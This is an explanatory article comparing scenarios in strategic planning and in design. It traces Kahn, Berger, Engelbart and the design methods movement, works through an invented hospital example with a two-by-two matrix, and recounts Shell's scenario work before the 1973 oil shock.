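# Scenarios in strategic planning and in design: common origins, separation and attempts to combine them

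## What "scenario" means in planning and in design

A scenario is an account of events that have not happened, written to help people think about them in advance. Strategic planners, who help companies and governments choose long-term courses of action, use the term for accounts of the wider world in which those choices will have to work. Designers, who shape products, services and computer systems, use it for accounts of a person using something that nobody has built yet. Some writers trace both practices to the 1960s. The two then developed separately, but more recently planners and designers have tried to combine them, hoping to improve strategy, imagine worlds in more detail, involve more people and consider the ethics of new technology earlier.

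The word "scenario" comes from the theatre. According to *Defining scenario* (Spaniol and Rowland, 2019), a scenario in the Italian commedia dell'arte covered the plot, the scenery, the characters and their props, and the instructions for the people working backstage. Very roughly, planners kept the part of this meaning that concerns the setting, and designers kept the part that concerns a person using an object.

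### The planning scenario

A planning scenario is one of a small set of plausible future contexts that an organisation builds to test a strategy or decision against all of them. The context is the part of the world that the organisation does not control, such as the age of the population, the law, the price of energy and the beliefs of people outside it. A scenario is plausible if its events could happen and are consistent with one another, whatever their probability. The organisation needs more than one scenario because the method depends on comparing them. Selin, Kimbell and colleagues call for two to four scenarios in *Scenarios and Design* (2015), but sets can be larger in practice. The British government's set on artificial intelligence up to 2030 has five, according to Global Government Forum's *UK government sets out five AI scenarios to stress-test policy* (2026).

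Selin and colleagues, following the Oxford school of scenario planning, define a strategy as what one intends to do and scenarios as the possible futures in which one may have to do it. People new to the field often confuse the two. A hospital that decides to treat heart patients in their own homes has a strategy. Its scenarios would cover questions such as whether the country will have enough nurses to visit those patients in 2040. Any question the organisation could settle by its own decision belongs to the strategy, so a pair of "scenarios" called "we expand" and "we stay small" is a list of options.

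Planning scenarios also differ from forecasts, though planners disagree on this point. Most forecasting models project past trends forward, and their users can vary the assumptions to get a high, a medium and a low result. *The Futures Toolkit* (2024), a manual for British civil servants from the Government Office for Science, points out that all three results rest on one fixed view of how the system works, which grows less reliable the further ahead one looks. Three forecasts of demand for home nursing might differ only in the number of patients, whereas a set of scenarios could include a world in which families do the nursing and the profession has shrunk to a few specialists. Nobody expects any one scenario to come true in full, although parts of several may. A scenario's date is mostly a vantage point. Selin and colleagues note that people write scenarios for 2040 to look at the present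 from there, not to use them in 2039.

This refusal to predict is most typical of intuitive logics, the school associated with the oil company Shell, which builds scenarios by reasoned group judgement. Other planners calculate probabilities. *The current state of scenario development* (Bishop, Hines and Collins, 2007) lists some two dozen techniques, including cross-impact analysis, in which experts estimate how each event would change the chances of the others and a computer runs many simulations from these estimates to get probabilities. Without probabilities, a hospital that knows its plan fails in one of four scenarios cannot work out how much to spend on guarding against that scenario, because it does not know how likely the scenario is.

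### What planners agree on

Planners have complained for decades that nobody can agree on what a scenario is. To check this, Spaniol and Rowland searched a digital library of planning literature going back to 1967 for the phrases "a scenario is" and "scenarios are", and found 405 passages. They removed those that mentioned scenarios without defining them or covered only what a scenario is not, which left 77 definitions. They then counted how often each word appeared and sorted the 26 most frequent terms, which occur 378 times in total, into six groups.

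Words about time, nearly all of them "future", are the most common, with 100 uses. Words for outside circumstances, such as "event", "environment" and "world", appear 70 times, as do words for possibility, plausibility and consistency. Words for story and description appear 59 times, words for sets 57 times, and words for difference between scenarios 23 times. Spaniol and Rowland combined these groups into one definition. A scenario is set in the future, concerns an external context, is possible and plausible, takes the form of a narrative, and belongs to a systematic set whose members differ in some meaningful way. They concluded that the field is not confused and should stop saying that it is.

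The count's strongest support is for "future", which appears in 53 of the 77 definitions. The evidence that scenarios come in sets is weaker, because 30 of the 57 uses are of "system", "element", "part" and "model", which a writer can use without meaning that scenarios come in groups. The 77 definitions also include paraphrases and quotations of earlier ones, so a much-copied definition counts more than once. The library came mainly from the intuitive-logics school, so the solid agreement Spaniol and Rowland found is agreement within that school.

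### The design scenario

A design scenario is a short story in which a person with a goal uses a product, service or system that does not yet exist. Selin and colleagues describe it as a story of someone encountering a product or service in day-to-day life, with details that the designer has observed or made up. It may be a page of text, a storyboard or a video. In computing, a family of methods called scenario-based design uses such stories to develop systems.

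The story helps because it forces the writer to make small decisions. Anyone who writes that a patient steps on a scale has to decide where the scale stands and whether the patient can read it without her glasses.

Designers have other devices for the same purpose. A persona is an invented character, based on research, who represents a group of users or stakeholders, and a design scenario often has a persona as its main character. A prototype is a rough working or mock version of a thing, such as a cardboard scale with a painted dial, that designers make to learn from people's reactions. Design fiction means making objects, films or texts that seem to come from an imagined future, in order to provoke discussion of it. An example would be a letter dated 2040 in which a hospital fines a patient for failing to weigh herself.

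Spaniol and Rowland turned their six features into a flowchart for telling scenarios from things that resemble them. By this test, which comes from planning, a design scenario is not a scenario. It is a narrative set in the future and is usually plausible, but its subject is a person and a thing, the wider context stays in the background, and it normally stands alone.

The distinction is less clear in practice, since planners also write small stories about everyday life. Bishop and colleagues list "day in the life" scenarios among the planning kinds, and the Government Office for Science recommends them for making a finished set of scenarios more vivid. Planners use these stories to show what each world is like, following a similar person through each one in turn, whereas designers keep the world the same and change the thing being designed.

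### The two-by-two method, with an invented hospital

The most common way to build a set of planning scenarios is to cross two uncertainties in a matrix and describe the four futures that result. Bishop and colleagues call this matrix the default technique and regret that many practitioners know no other. The steps below follow the Government Office for Science, and the hospital and patients in the example are invented. The hospital wants to use home monitoring for people with heart failure, a condition in which the heart pumps too weakly and fluid can collect in the body. It has to decide now on contracts, buildings and staff for a service that will run in 2040.

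A group of at least eight to twelve people lists the political, economic, social, technological, legal and environmental forces for change. The hospital's list includes an ageing population, the supply of community nurses, the price of sensors, households' willingness to let health data leave the home, and the rules on who may change a prescription.

The group sorts the drivers by importance and certainty, looking for those that are both important and uncertain. Ageing is important but close to certain, so it goes into all four worlds and cannot serve as an axis. Cheaper sensors look certain and matter less. The United Nations Development Programme (UNDP) suggests judging certainty by whether the team agrees on how a driver will develop. This is quick, but a team whose members share a mistaken assumption will mark it as certain.

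The hospital's staff next turn the uncertainties into axes and pick two. Each axis runs between two opposite outcomes, not necessarily a good one and a bad one. The staff vote for nurses (plentiful or scarce) and health data (households share it or keep it private). The hospital controls neither. It can recruit nurses from its neighbours, but it cannot make the country train more. UNDP also wants the two uncertainties to be independent, because if one caused the other, some of the four combinations would be hard to believe. These two are not fully independent, since a shortage of nurses might push families to accept sensors. The staff keep them anyway because people could also refuse sensors during a shortage.

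**Describe and name the four worlds.** Everyone works on all four. The accompanying worksheet, the Government Office for Science's *Scenarios*, allows fifteen minutes for each and asks about work, schooling, shopping and politics as well as the matter in hand. The names should share a theme and should not betray which world the group prefers. That is harder than it sounds. One of the worlds in the office's own set on British society in 2050 is called "Atomised Society". The hospital's staff name theirs after parts of an old-fashioned house:

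- *Front Room*: nurses are plentiful and households share data. Care at home is ordinary, and the nurse who visits has already seen the week's readings.
- *Hall Telephone*: households share data but nurses are scarce. Advice arrives quickly and from a distance, and a visit is a rare event.
- *Doorstep*: nurses are plentiful but households keep their data in. After years of leaks, people trust a nurse they know and nothing with an aerial.
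- *Kitchen Table*: nurses are scarce and households keep their data in. Relatives and neighbours do most of the caring, with varying skill.

The hospital's designers then present a design scenario. Doreen Pask is 81, has heart failure and lives alone on the second floor. On a Thursday in 2040, she wants to catch the 10.15 bus to her sister's. At 7.40 she steps on the scale by the bathroom door, which sends her weight to the hospital. She is two kilos heavier than on Monday, which can mean that fluid is collecting. A nurse at the monitoring centre rings at 8.15 to ask about her ankles and her breathing. At nine a community nurse brings a higher dose of the tablets that drain the fluid. Doreen takes one, complains that she will need the toilet on the bus, and leaves in time to catch it.

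In the last stage, the stress test, the group decides for each world whether the plan is robust, redundant or in need of modification. The Government Office for Science forbids changing a world to make the plan work better.

In *Front Room* the story runs to the end without trouble. The designers had been assuming this world all along, probably without noticing.

In *Hall Telephone* the weight arrives, the telephone rings at 8.15, and nobody comes at nine. The hospital could leave a few spare tablets in the flat and have the nurse tell Doreen to take one. This fix depends on whether the law lets a nurse change a dose without seeing the patient, a driver the staff had listed and then dropped.

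In *Doorstep*, the story stops working at 7.40 because Doreen refuses to have a scale that reports on her. A nurse already weighs her on Tuesdays and Fridays and will find the extra two kilos a day late, so the monitoring centre is almost redundant. At most, it could be replaced by a scale that keeps its readings in the flat for the nurse.

In *Kitchen Table* there is no reading and no visit. An ordinary scale, a card on the fridge with the two-kilo rule and a number to ring, and a neighbour who looks in at breakfast might still work.

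The scale and the rule are useful in all four worlds, while the monitoring centre is worth its cost in only two. So without knowing which world is coming, the hospital might buy scales that work with or without a connection, teach patients the rule, and take the centre on a short lease. An invented case can only show how the pieces fit together, and a real team might have reached the same short lease by common sense.

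Bishop and colleagues think it is very hard to capture the uncertainties of the future in the matrix's two dimensions, and the forgotten prescription rule is a small example of this. The older technique of morphological analysis allows any number of dimensions, but five uncertainties with three outcomes each give 243 combinations, which someone then has to narrow down. Ramirez and Wilkinson (2014), in *Rethinking the 2×2 scenario method*, add that planners of the same school interpret the matrix in significantly different ways, so it is less simple than it looks.

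| | Planning scenario | Design scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Scale | A country, a market or a whole society | A room, a street, a morning |
| Number of futures | Usually two to four, for comparison | Usually one, often unstated |
| Who acts | Governments, firms, populations | One person with a thing in hand |
| What it is for | Testing a strategy against contexts nobody in the organisation controls | Working out what a thing should do and how people would use it |

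## Scenarios in the 1960s: Herman Kahn, Gaston Berger and the designers of the time

Planners got the word "scenario" from the American nuclear strategist Herman Kahn, who spent years doing calculations before he turned to storytelling. Kahn trained as a physicist and in 1947, aged 25, joined the RAND Corporation, a research organisation that worked for the US Air Force. There he specialised in the Monte Carlo method, which estimates the chance of an outcome by running a process many times with random inputs. He liked to explain it with solitaire. Calculating the chance of winning from every possible order of the cards would take more than a lifetime, but one could estimate it by playing a thousand games and counting the wins.

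*How Scenarios Became Corporate Strategies* (Fosbrook, 2017) follows Kahn's growing doubts about his own speciality through the 1950s. In a 1957 RAND survey, Kahn and his colleague Irwin Mann separated statistical uncertainty, which an analyst can calculate, from what they called real uncertainty. An analyst can calculate how many bombers in a hundred will break down on the way, but not how a government will weigh the lives of its own civilians against those of soldiers or neutrals, because that depends on what people assume and want. Kahn and Mann also listed ten common pitfalls for analysts. They worried most about "modelism", an attachment to the model at the expense of the problem.

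From the late 1950s, RAND analysts wrote scenarios to cover what their models left out. To judge a future weapon, they had to imagine the war in which it would be used, and no statistics existed for that war. By the usual account, the word "scenario" came from Leo Rosten, a humorist and screenwriter who advised RAND. It was an old Hollywood term for the outline of a film, and Kahn's scenarios could read much like film scripts. In one, a Soviet general tells Khrushchev that if Khrushchev presses three hundred buttons, he has a good chance of getting away unharmed. Khrushchev answers that the Americans are on fifteen-minute alert, and starts to worry about spies. The scene is meant to show what might make a leader hesitate even when the calculation favors an attack.

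A scenario of this kind had to show how the situation might come about, step by step, and what each actor could do at each step to prevent it, divert it or help it along.

### The Hudson Institute

Kahn left RAND in 1961 and founded the Hudson Institute, a think tank north of New York City, with the defence analyst Max Singer and the mathematician Donald Brennan. He had become famous the year before for *On Thermonuclear War*, which argued that a country could survive a nuclear war. The institute kept working for the military, and a report it wrote in 1963 for the Pentagon's Advanced Research Projects Agency shows how the war scenarios became more general.

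In the report's method, analysts choose themes, such as political or military factors, and list possible developments under each: a population explosion, a nuclear stalemate, ban-the-bomb movements. They then combine items from the lists into worlds, which are named with Greek letters. The Alpha worlds are mostly peaceful and prosperous, and the Beta worlds have structural stresses. An analyst can extend present trends, start from a set of actors and look for an environment, start from an environment and look for actors, or work backwards from a desired future. Kahn did not care much for extending trends because he thought the interesting cases involved several forces changing at once.

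The lists owe a lot to the sociologist Robert Merton. Merton wanted researchers to set out their concepts and assumptions in an explicit scheme, which he called a paradigm, so that others could check the work and build on it. Kahn quoted at length Merton's account of the uses of such schemes in the 1963 report, and repeated it almost word for word in his best-known book about the future.

That book was *The Year 2000*, which Kahn wrote with his Hudson colleague Anthony Wiener and published in 1967. It grew out of the Commission on the Year 2000, a mostly academic group led by the sociologist Daniel Bell, which Kahn joined in 1965 at the invitation of the American Academy of Arts and Sciences. The commission paid Hudson to produce the scenarios, and Kahn and Wiener assembled them in a hurry. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation that reviewed Kahn's forecasts, describes the book as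 five years of Hudson's work cobbled together. It became a bestseller, which surprised those involved.

### How "The Year 2000" worked

Kahn and Wiener first built a baseline from thirteen trends that they believed had been running for decades, including the spread of secular and humanist values, the accumulation of scientific and technical innovations, and population growth. They assumed that all thirteen would continue and called the result "surprise-free". This baseline was the Standard World, in which growth and technology end desperate poverty and most of the remaining misery comes from the anxieties of being rich.

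A "surprise-free" projection can still be unlikely. If each of the thirteen trends had a 90% chance of lasting until 2000, independently of the others, the chance that all of them lasted would be 0.9^13, or about one in four. With a 95% chance for each trend, it would be about one in two. These probabilities are invented, but Kahn and Wiener made the same point when they said it would be very surprising if thirty-three years went by without surprises.

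So they added the Canonical Variations, in which the Standard World became more integrated, more inward-looking, or fell into greater disarray. An integrated world might coordinate its politics and economy while shutting poorer countries out of the decisions. In a world of disarray, NATO might collapse.

Kahn and Wiener described one main world, the Standard World, and several variations that they thought less likely, whereas the four worlds in the previous section's hospital example had equal standing. Readers can see exactly what each variation changes, but they may remember the Standard World and forget the rest. The social philosopher William Irwin Thompson attacked Kahn for projecting the growth of corporations and machines at the expense of individuals, society and the environment. Fosbrook thinks this criticism of the Standard World is fair, but replies that Hudson always presented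 the variations beside it. The reply is less convincing for the 1970s, when, by Fosbrook's own account, Hudson's reports for corporate clients contained more straight-line growth and less of the earlier nuance.

Kahn (1967), in *The Use of Scenarios*, an extract from the book, defines a scenario as a description of a hypothetical sequence of events that could plausibly lead to some situation. Strictly speaking, then, the main world of 2000 and its variations are situations that scenarios lead to, not scenarios themselves. Later planners use the word for both. The sequence interested Kahn because it has branching points, where a critical choice sends events one way or the other, and an analyst can go back and follow the branch not taken.

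Bell described the commission's purpose slightly differently again. As quoted in the magazine American Scientist, he wanted to sketch "alternative futures", meaning the likely results of different choices, so that policymakers could see what they would have to give up to get what they wanted. Planners now put the results of their own choices under strategy rather than in the scenarios, but in 1967 nobody had yet separated the two.

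### What Kahn thought scenarios were good for

Kahn defended scenarios mostly as a remedy for analysts' bad habits. People who know that 2000 will differ from 1965 still reason as if it will not. He called this "carry-over" thinking, and a story set in 2000 makes it harder to do. People who work with abstractions also skip the details, since usually no one set of details seems more worth studying than any other. Kahn advised picking a few cases, arbitrarily if necessary, and working them through.

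A story also lets a reader consider politics, economics, military affairs and a particular leader's temperament together. It can show a principle that the complications of real cases would obscure, and it can substitute for real cases when there are too few. Nobody had fought a war in which both sides had nuclear weapons, so analysts used artificial case histories or gave real crises, such as Suez and Berlin, different endings. Kahn admits that scenarios may do little or nothing for the possibilities they leave out.

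Some critics complained that only a paranoid mind could invent the plots and provocations in military scenarios. Kahn replied that such things happen in the real world anyway, and that a planner's job is to worry about what can go wrong. Others thought scenarios were so remote from reality that they might mislead. He replied that scenarios are not predictions, that critics cannot be sure a scenario is unrealistic when nobody yet knows what will happen, and that a silly scenario does not discredit the method.

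If, as the second answer holds, nobody can tell whether a story about 2000 has lost touch with reality, then nobody can tell whether it is plausible either, yet Kahn calls plausibility "a great virtue". His test is that the story should start from a reasonable version of the present and that its characters should behave as analysts and policymakers expect people to behave. By this test, plausibility depends on what the audience expects. Kahn seems to have seen the danger, because he also warns against considering only plausible cases. History, he says, often produces events that observers would have found implausible beforehand and sometimes still do afterwards.

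None of this is evidence that scenarios improved anyone's decisions, and the little evidence from the time is discouraging. In 1967, seven of Hudson's eleven contracts for the US Office of Civil Defense led to work that was less useful than expected or needed major revision, though that work may not all have involved scenarios. Companies still joined Hudson's Futures Program, which from 1964 offered them reports, newsletters and seminars for between $5,000 and $25,000. Kahn lectured at these seminars for days at a time with two slide projectors and hundreds of charts, mixing jokes and provocations with analysis. One Hudson report carries a warning that its charts may be unintelligible without the talk. Planners from Shell, whose own method is described later, first encountered scenarios at Kahn's lectures.

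### Berger and the desired future

Gaston Berger had meanwhile been developing a French approach to the future that he called *prospective*. He was a philosopher who had run a business before becoming the senior official in charge of French universities. He founded a centre for *prospective* in Paris in 1957 and died in 1960, so his contribution falls almost entirely in the 1950s. In his best-known image, a man leading a cart at walking pace along a familiar road at night needs only a poor lantern, but a car travelling fast through unknown country needs strong headlights. A society that changes quickly likewise has to look further ahead.

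Berger held that the future depends partly on what people want, and that the purpose of studying it is to decide what to want and then act on that decision. This made more sense in France than at RAND, because a government that builds railways and power stations controls much more of its own future than a strategist trying to guess what Khrushchev is thinking. *Futures Studies as Human and Social Activity*, an encyclopedia article, names Berger among the French founders of the field, along with Bertrand de Jouvenel and Pierre Massé, who ran the national economic plan.

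Kahn and the French differed in emphasis. Kahn's 1963 list included working backwards from a desired future as one technique among several, whereas for the French this was closer to the purpose of the whole exercise. Selin and colleagues name both Kahn and Berger as founders of scenario planning and write of its "inception(s)". The optional plural is about right, because the two traditions differed but had some contact. De Jouvenel's Futuribles project began in Paris in 1960 with money from the American Ford Foundation. Bell went to its 1963 conference and, according to Fosbrook, took up the study of the future as a result. Kahn joined Bell's commission two years later.

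### What the designers were doing

Designers in those years were mostly trying to get closer to the kind of analysis that Kahn was moving away from. In September 1962, engineers, architects and industrial designers met at Imperial College London for the Conference on Design Methods. Members of the design methods movement usually date its start to this conference. They thought modern products and buildings had become too complicated to design by intuition and drawing alone. They wanted explicit procedures and looked for them in fields such as operational research, which British scientists had developed in wartime to improve the use of radar and aircraft.

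The architect Christopher Alexander took this furthest in *Notes on the Synthesis of Form* (1964). In his worked example, a village in India, he listed 141 needs, from the treatment of cattle to the supply of water, and marked every pair where meeting one need would help or hinder the other. He then divided the needs into groups so that those within a group interacted strongly and the groups interacted only weakly with one another. A designer could draw a diagram to solve each group, then combine the diagrams. The method doesn't use stories and hardly considers the future, since the designer starts with a given set of needs and looks for a form that meets them.

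In *The Sciences of the Artificial* (1969), Herbert Simon, an American who worked across economics, psychology and computing, gave a widely quoted definition of design as devising "courses of action aimed at changing existing situations into preferred ones". By this definition, a doctor who prescribes a remedy is designing, and so is a manager who draws up a sales plan.

The closest thing to a modern design scenario came from outside the design professions, from Douglas Engelbart, an engineer at the Stanford Research Institute in California who wanted to use computers to increase people's ability to solve problems. His report *Augmenting Human Intellect* (1962) describes an imaginary architect working with such a system. He sits at a screen about three feet on each side, with a keyboard, a pointer and a computer that Engelbart calls his "clerk". He calls up a view of a steep site, places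 a building on it, changes its shape and moves it a few feet. He checks whether sunlight from the windows could dazzle drivers on the road above, and the clerk finds one window that will do so between 6:00 and 6:30 on midsummer mornings. Then he goes through a list of the people who will live or work in the building, following each of them through the day to see how the doors swing and where the corridors will fill up.

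No machine could do this in 1962, so the passage is a design scenario by the definition in the first section. It also contains a second scenario, since the architect tests his building by telling himself stories about its occupants.

### Did the two practices share an origin?

Later writers who compare the fields tend to look for common ground in Simon. Selin and colleagues say that scenarios and design share, at their core, the intent behind his definition of design. Candy and Potter (2019) open a collection on design and futures by quoting it in *Introduction to the Special Issue*, and add that designers and futurists have turned out to have much in common. These resemblances are not enough to establish a common origin, and the evidence for one varies a lot depending on whether one looks at the people, the word "scenario" or the ideas.

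In the United States, some of the people and institutions involved in scenarios and in design were connected. The Air Force paid for much of RAND's work and also for Engelbart's report. Simon consulted for RAND in the 1950s. In 1956 he and two colleagues used RAND's computer, the JOHNNIAC, to run a program that proved theorems in logic. Kahn had helped adapt the Monte Carlo method to the same machine. The Stanford Research Institute was a client of the Hudson Institute during the 1960s, and in 1967 it began its own research on alternative futures, in a different part of the organisation from Engelbart's. *Toward the Year 2000* (1967), the issue of *Daedalus* in which Bell's commission published its first results, contains an article by Kahn and Wiener and another by Donald Schön on technological forecasting. Schön later wrote about how professionals think, drawing partly on observations of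 an architect teaching a student, and became one of the authors whom design researchers cite most.

These links show that people were near one another, but not that anyone passed on a method. Bell went to a meeting in Paris, came back and started doing something new, but nothing comparable connects Kahn's scenarios to Engelbart's architect or to the London conference. The influence on Kahn that Fosbrook documents most fully is that of Merton, a sociologist. This agrees with Kristóf and Nováky's *The Story of Futures Studies*, which traces the roots of the wider field to sociology and policy sciences.

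The shared word "scenario" is the weakest evidence of a common origin. Kahn's circle took it from film in the 1950s. In French planning it became prominent only around 1971, when the regional planning agency DATAR published a "scenario of the unacceptable", a picture of France in 2000 if the trends of the time continued. Writers on computing date their own use of scenarios to the 1980s. By then the word had been used in business and journalism for years, and a software designer could have picked it up from planners, the cinema or a newspaper.

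Shared vocabulary can also mislead. "Morphological" appears in Kahn's 1963 list and in the proceedings of the 1962 London conference. Kahn used it to mean starting from an environment and looking for actors to put in it, while the engineers meant the technique that would have given the hospital 243 worlds. The astronomer Fritz Zwicky devised that technique and planners adopted it later, so in this case the two fields do share an origin outside both.

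Simon's definition of design is too broad to show any special kinship between designers and scenario planners, since it also makes designers of doctors and sales managers. It fits the strategy part of planning but not the scenarios that test the strategy. It fits Berger best among the planners, because he wanted to choose a future and work towards it.

Systems thinking, the study of a problem as a set of interacting parts, is a better candidate. Both fields took it from wartime operational research and the larger studies that followed, but they were moving in opposite directions. Kahn had done the calculations, found that the important assumptions lay outside them, and turned to stories, while the design methods movement had found intuition inadequate and turned to systematic procedure. Around 1970, Alexander disowned the whole subject of design methods, and the designer John Christopher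 Jones, who had helped to organise the London conference, turned against the attempt to fit life into a logical framework. Designers therefore reached doubts similar to Kahn's independently, about a decade after he did.

The closest match is between Kahn's advice to work through particular cases and Engelbart's practice, as in his example of the window and the midsummer sun. There is no sign that either man got the idea from the other, and novelists had long known it.

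Kahn's scenarios and the systematic design of the 1960s both came out of wartime and post-war research on complex systems, partly with the same military money and sometimes in the same buildings. Both also dealt with things for which no data could exist. But these cases don't support the stronger claim that planners and designers began with one practice of scenario-writing and later divided it between them. The two kinds of scenario also date mainly from other decades, since RAND's scenarios and Berger's *prospective* belong to the 1950s and scenario-based design to the 1980s. In the 1960s, planning scenarios reached a wide public, while Engelbart wrote a design scenario but did not found a school of it.

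## Scenarios at Shell: the planning tradition takes shape

In 1965 the oil company Shell introduced a planning system called Unified Planning Machinery, which covered every stage of the business from the well to the petrol station. It looked six years ahead, the first year in detail and the next five in outline. The French economist Pierre Wack, who later ran Shell's scenario work, thought that managers had unconsciously designed it for a world of "more of the same". Most later accounts of what happened next rely on two articles that Wack published in 1985, after he had retired. The first, *Scenarios: Uncharted Waters Ahead*, covers the years up to the 1973 oil shock and is Wack's own recollection, published twelve years after the shock.

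Six years is a short time in the oil business, where a new facility typically takes five years to bring into service and fifteen to pay off. Shell therefore also studied the year 2000, partly because of Herman Kahn's work at the Hudson Institute. One study concluded that the industry could not go on expanding and that the buyers' market in oil would become a sellers' market. Shell then asked a dozen of its largest companies and divisions to look fifteen years ahead.

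Wack was working for the French subsidiary at the time. He and his colleagues did not know whether natural gas, the only fuel that could compete with oil, would be plentiful, or whether France would open up an oil market that favoured national companies. Combining these two uncertainties gave them four scenarios, arranged like the hospital's four worlds in the first section. Wack found them of little use. Describing each one in the detail of a normal plan would have almost quadrupled the work, and together they suggested only obvious strategies that conflicted with one another. He came to regard this kind of exercise as a first step, although many planners now treat it as the whole method.

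### The first scenarios and the managers' reaction

In 1971 Wack moved to London to lead a scenario team with Ted Newland, a Shell executive who had started the company's long-term studies. They began with four scenarios. The first was "surprise-free" and came almost unchanged from the old planning system. In the second, the governments of oil-producing countries tripled their tax on each barrel, which slowed the world economy. In the third, growth was half as fast as in the first. In the fourth, coal and nuclear power took business away from oil.

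The four scenarios covered a wide range of futures and were each internally consistent, but Shell's top managers had no idea what to do with them. Wack thought the managers could handle uncertainty, since they regularly decided whether to spend $5 million or $50 million drilling for oil that might not be there. For those decisions, however, they had geological theory, comparisons with similar rock formations and familiar ways of spreading the risk. The scenarios presented uncertainties but gave the managers no comparable help in judging them.

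### Predetermined elements

Wack's remedy was to look for the parts of the future that could be predicted. He called these predetermined elements, meaning events that have already happened, or almost certainly will, but whose consequences have yet to appear. He gave the example of heavy monsoon rain on the upper basin of the Ganges. The river will flood within two days at Rishikesh, at the foot of the Himalayas, then three or four days later at Allahabad, and two days after that at Benares, so anyone in Benares who hears about the rain can predict the flood.

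To find the equivalent for oil, the planners asked what each producing country would want. They expected that for about five years the industry would find more oil in Iran than it pumped. After that, Iran's reserves would start to shrink, and it would make sense for Iran to stop raising production and raise the price instead. Wack said that he and his colleagues would have done the same in Iran's position.

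The oil companies' plans required Saudi Arabia to pump 20 million barrels a day by 1985, which would have earned more money than its government could usefully spend. Inflation and devaluation would reduce the value of the surplus in the bank, while oil left in the ground would keep its value. Indonesia, with its large population, could have spent the money but did not have enough oil. When the planners sorted the exporters by their reserves and their capacity to spend, they found no country with plenty of both.

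A higher price would not solve this. Suppose, with invented figures, that a country can usefully spend $10 million a day. It has to sell five million barrels a day at $2 a barrel, but only one million at $10. A higher price usually leads producers to sell more, but it gives this country a reason to sell less.

Meanwhile, demand was accelerating. Oil imports had grown by about one million barrels a day each year, then by two million, and the planners expected much larger increases from the mid-1970s. In the United States, domestic oil production had peaked, natural gas levelled off in 1972, the coal industry was holding back because everyone expected nuclear power, and too few nuclear plants were working. Even 3 or 4% growth in American energy use would therefore mean much more imported oil. Japan's economy was growing by 11 or 12% a year and its demand for oil by about 20%, fast enough to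 double in less than four years.

Wack concluded that a sharp rise in the price of oil was predetermined, while its date, its size and governments' reactions were uncertain. The comparison with the Ganges makes this conclusion seem a little more certain than it was, because rain that has fallen is a fact, whereas the Saudi government's future preferences were an inference, though a good one.

### The three miracles

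In September 1972 Wack presented six scenarios to Shell's top managers as a river that split into two branches and then into six. In the A branch, oil supplies ran short around 1975, when an agreement on the producers' taxes was due for renegotiation. In its three scenarios, either private companies dealt with the shortage, governments stepped in, or nobody solved it and there was an energy crisis.

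The B branch assumed that there would be enough oil, and Wack wanted to show how unlikely that was. One of its scenarios, which the planners called "three miracles", described roughly what Shell's managers already believed. The first miracle was geological. Shell's exploration staff gave each oil region a 30% chance of yielding the reserves needed by 1985, but the scenario required all of them to do so. If there were four such regions, and their chances were independent, the probability would be 0.3^4, or less than 1%. The second miracle was that the producing countries would willingly deplete their oil to suit their customers. The third was that there would be no wars, accidents or sudden peaks in demand, so the system would never need the spare capacity it lacked.

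Wack deliberately made this scenario implausible, although planners usually require scenarios to be plausible. It worked as an argument because it showed managers what they would have to believe to keep building refineries. In 1973 he dropped the B branch and added two "phantom" scenarios, in which the shock arrived five or fifteen years late. He considered these illusions too, and used them to estimate how much Shell would regret preparing too early. On the main question of whether the oil market was about to break down, Wack was much closer to making a forecast than the reputation of his method suggests.

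### Changing what managers saw

The talk impressed its audience, but in the following months no more than a third of Shell's critical decision centres acted on it. Wack decided he had been aiming at the wrong target. He thought that each manager makes choices that are sensible within their own mental model of the business, which he called a microcosm, and that a report contradicting this model has no more effect than "water on a stone".

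Wack's "decision scenario" therefore has to rest on a sound analysis of the forces at work and change managers' assumptions about how their world works, so that they rebuild their model of it themselves. In his second article, *Scenarios: Shooting the Rapids*, he recalls telling a well-known futurist that the futurist's six scenarios were beautifully written but "impenetrable", because managers would not know what to do with them. Wack's own 1972 set also had six scenarios. He later thought this was far too many, and regretted not giving them proper names.

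Shell's structure gave him another reason to work on managers' perceptions. The group consisted of some 300 companies in over 100 countries, and an oil shock would affect each country differently, so head office could not tell every company what to do. Managers who shared a picture of the new situation could make their own decisions without working against each other.

The planners also started working from managers' own worries. According to Fosbrook, they often opened interviews by asking executives what they would want to know about the future if the interviewer were a wizard. In 1973 they told the exploration managers that they were about to lose most of their concessions. They told the refiners and marketers that oil was becoming a low-growth industry, in which a year or two of rising demand would no longer make up for overbuilding. Wack thought these scenarios worked, but he admitted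 that the events of October 1973 persuaded those who still had doubts.

### What Shell foresaw and what it did

In October 1973, Arab producers cut off oil to countries that supported Israel in the Yom Kippur War. The price rose within weeks from about $2.50 a barrel to $11. Shell (2013), in an anniversary book on its scenarios, says the crisis shocked the global economy but not Shell. It credits the scenarios with billions of dollars in gains from refineries and installations that the company sold or decided not to replace.

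The prices in Shell's old scenario books look less impressive. *A History of Energy and Societal Scenarios for a World in Transition* (Jefferson, 2022) goes back through them. Jefferson became Shell's chief economist in January 1974. The British government also produced scenarios, written in 1973 by a policy staff that advised the prime minister, Edward Heath. Victor Rothschild, formerly Shell's research director, headed the staff. *'No Solution to the Immediate Crisis'* (Turnbull, 2022) reconstructs this work from government archives and Wack's papers.

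| Date | Source of the price | Dollars a barrel |
|---|---|---|
| January 1971 | Shell's planners, the most they could conceive of by 1975 | 2.75 |
| January 1973 | Shell's scenario book, highest scenario | 6.15 |
| May 1973 | Heath's policy staff, "crisis" scenario | 9 |
| Winter of 1973–74 | Actual price | About 11 |

Shell's planners foresaw that power would shift to the producers and that oil prices would jump before 1980, probably around 1975. They did not foresee the date or the size of the rise. According to Jefferson, the name "the rapids", which Wack gives to the 1973 scenarios, first appeared in a book of October 1974, a year after the shock. Jefferson also recalls privately telling Shell's chairman, David Barran, to expect $10 to $12 a barrel, but that too is one insider's memory. The claims made for the scenarios are still growing. *How to Make Scenario Planning Stick* (Schoemaker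 and Phadnis, 2026) says that one of them anticipated a tripling of the price, which is more than the highest figure in Shell's book and less than the actual rise.

The archives show that Shell acted on its analysis by warning governments. Barran went to see Heath in October 1971, and in December 1973 Jim Davidson, the head of planning, explained the crisis to senior civil servants, the most senior of whom slept through most of the talk. BP also saw trouble coming and warned the British government, while the Department of Trade and Industry went on expecting oil prices to fall.

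These warnings also served Shell's interests. Turnbull argues that Shell encouraged governments to save energy partly because it feared they would otherwise nationalise or control the industry. In *Ghost in a Shell*, Andersson (2021) similarly sees the scenarios as a means of persuading governments and the public, as well as managers, that the world would go on needing multinational oil companies.

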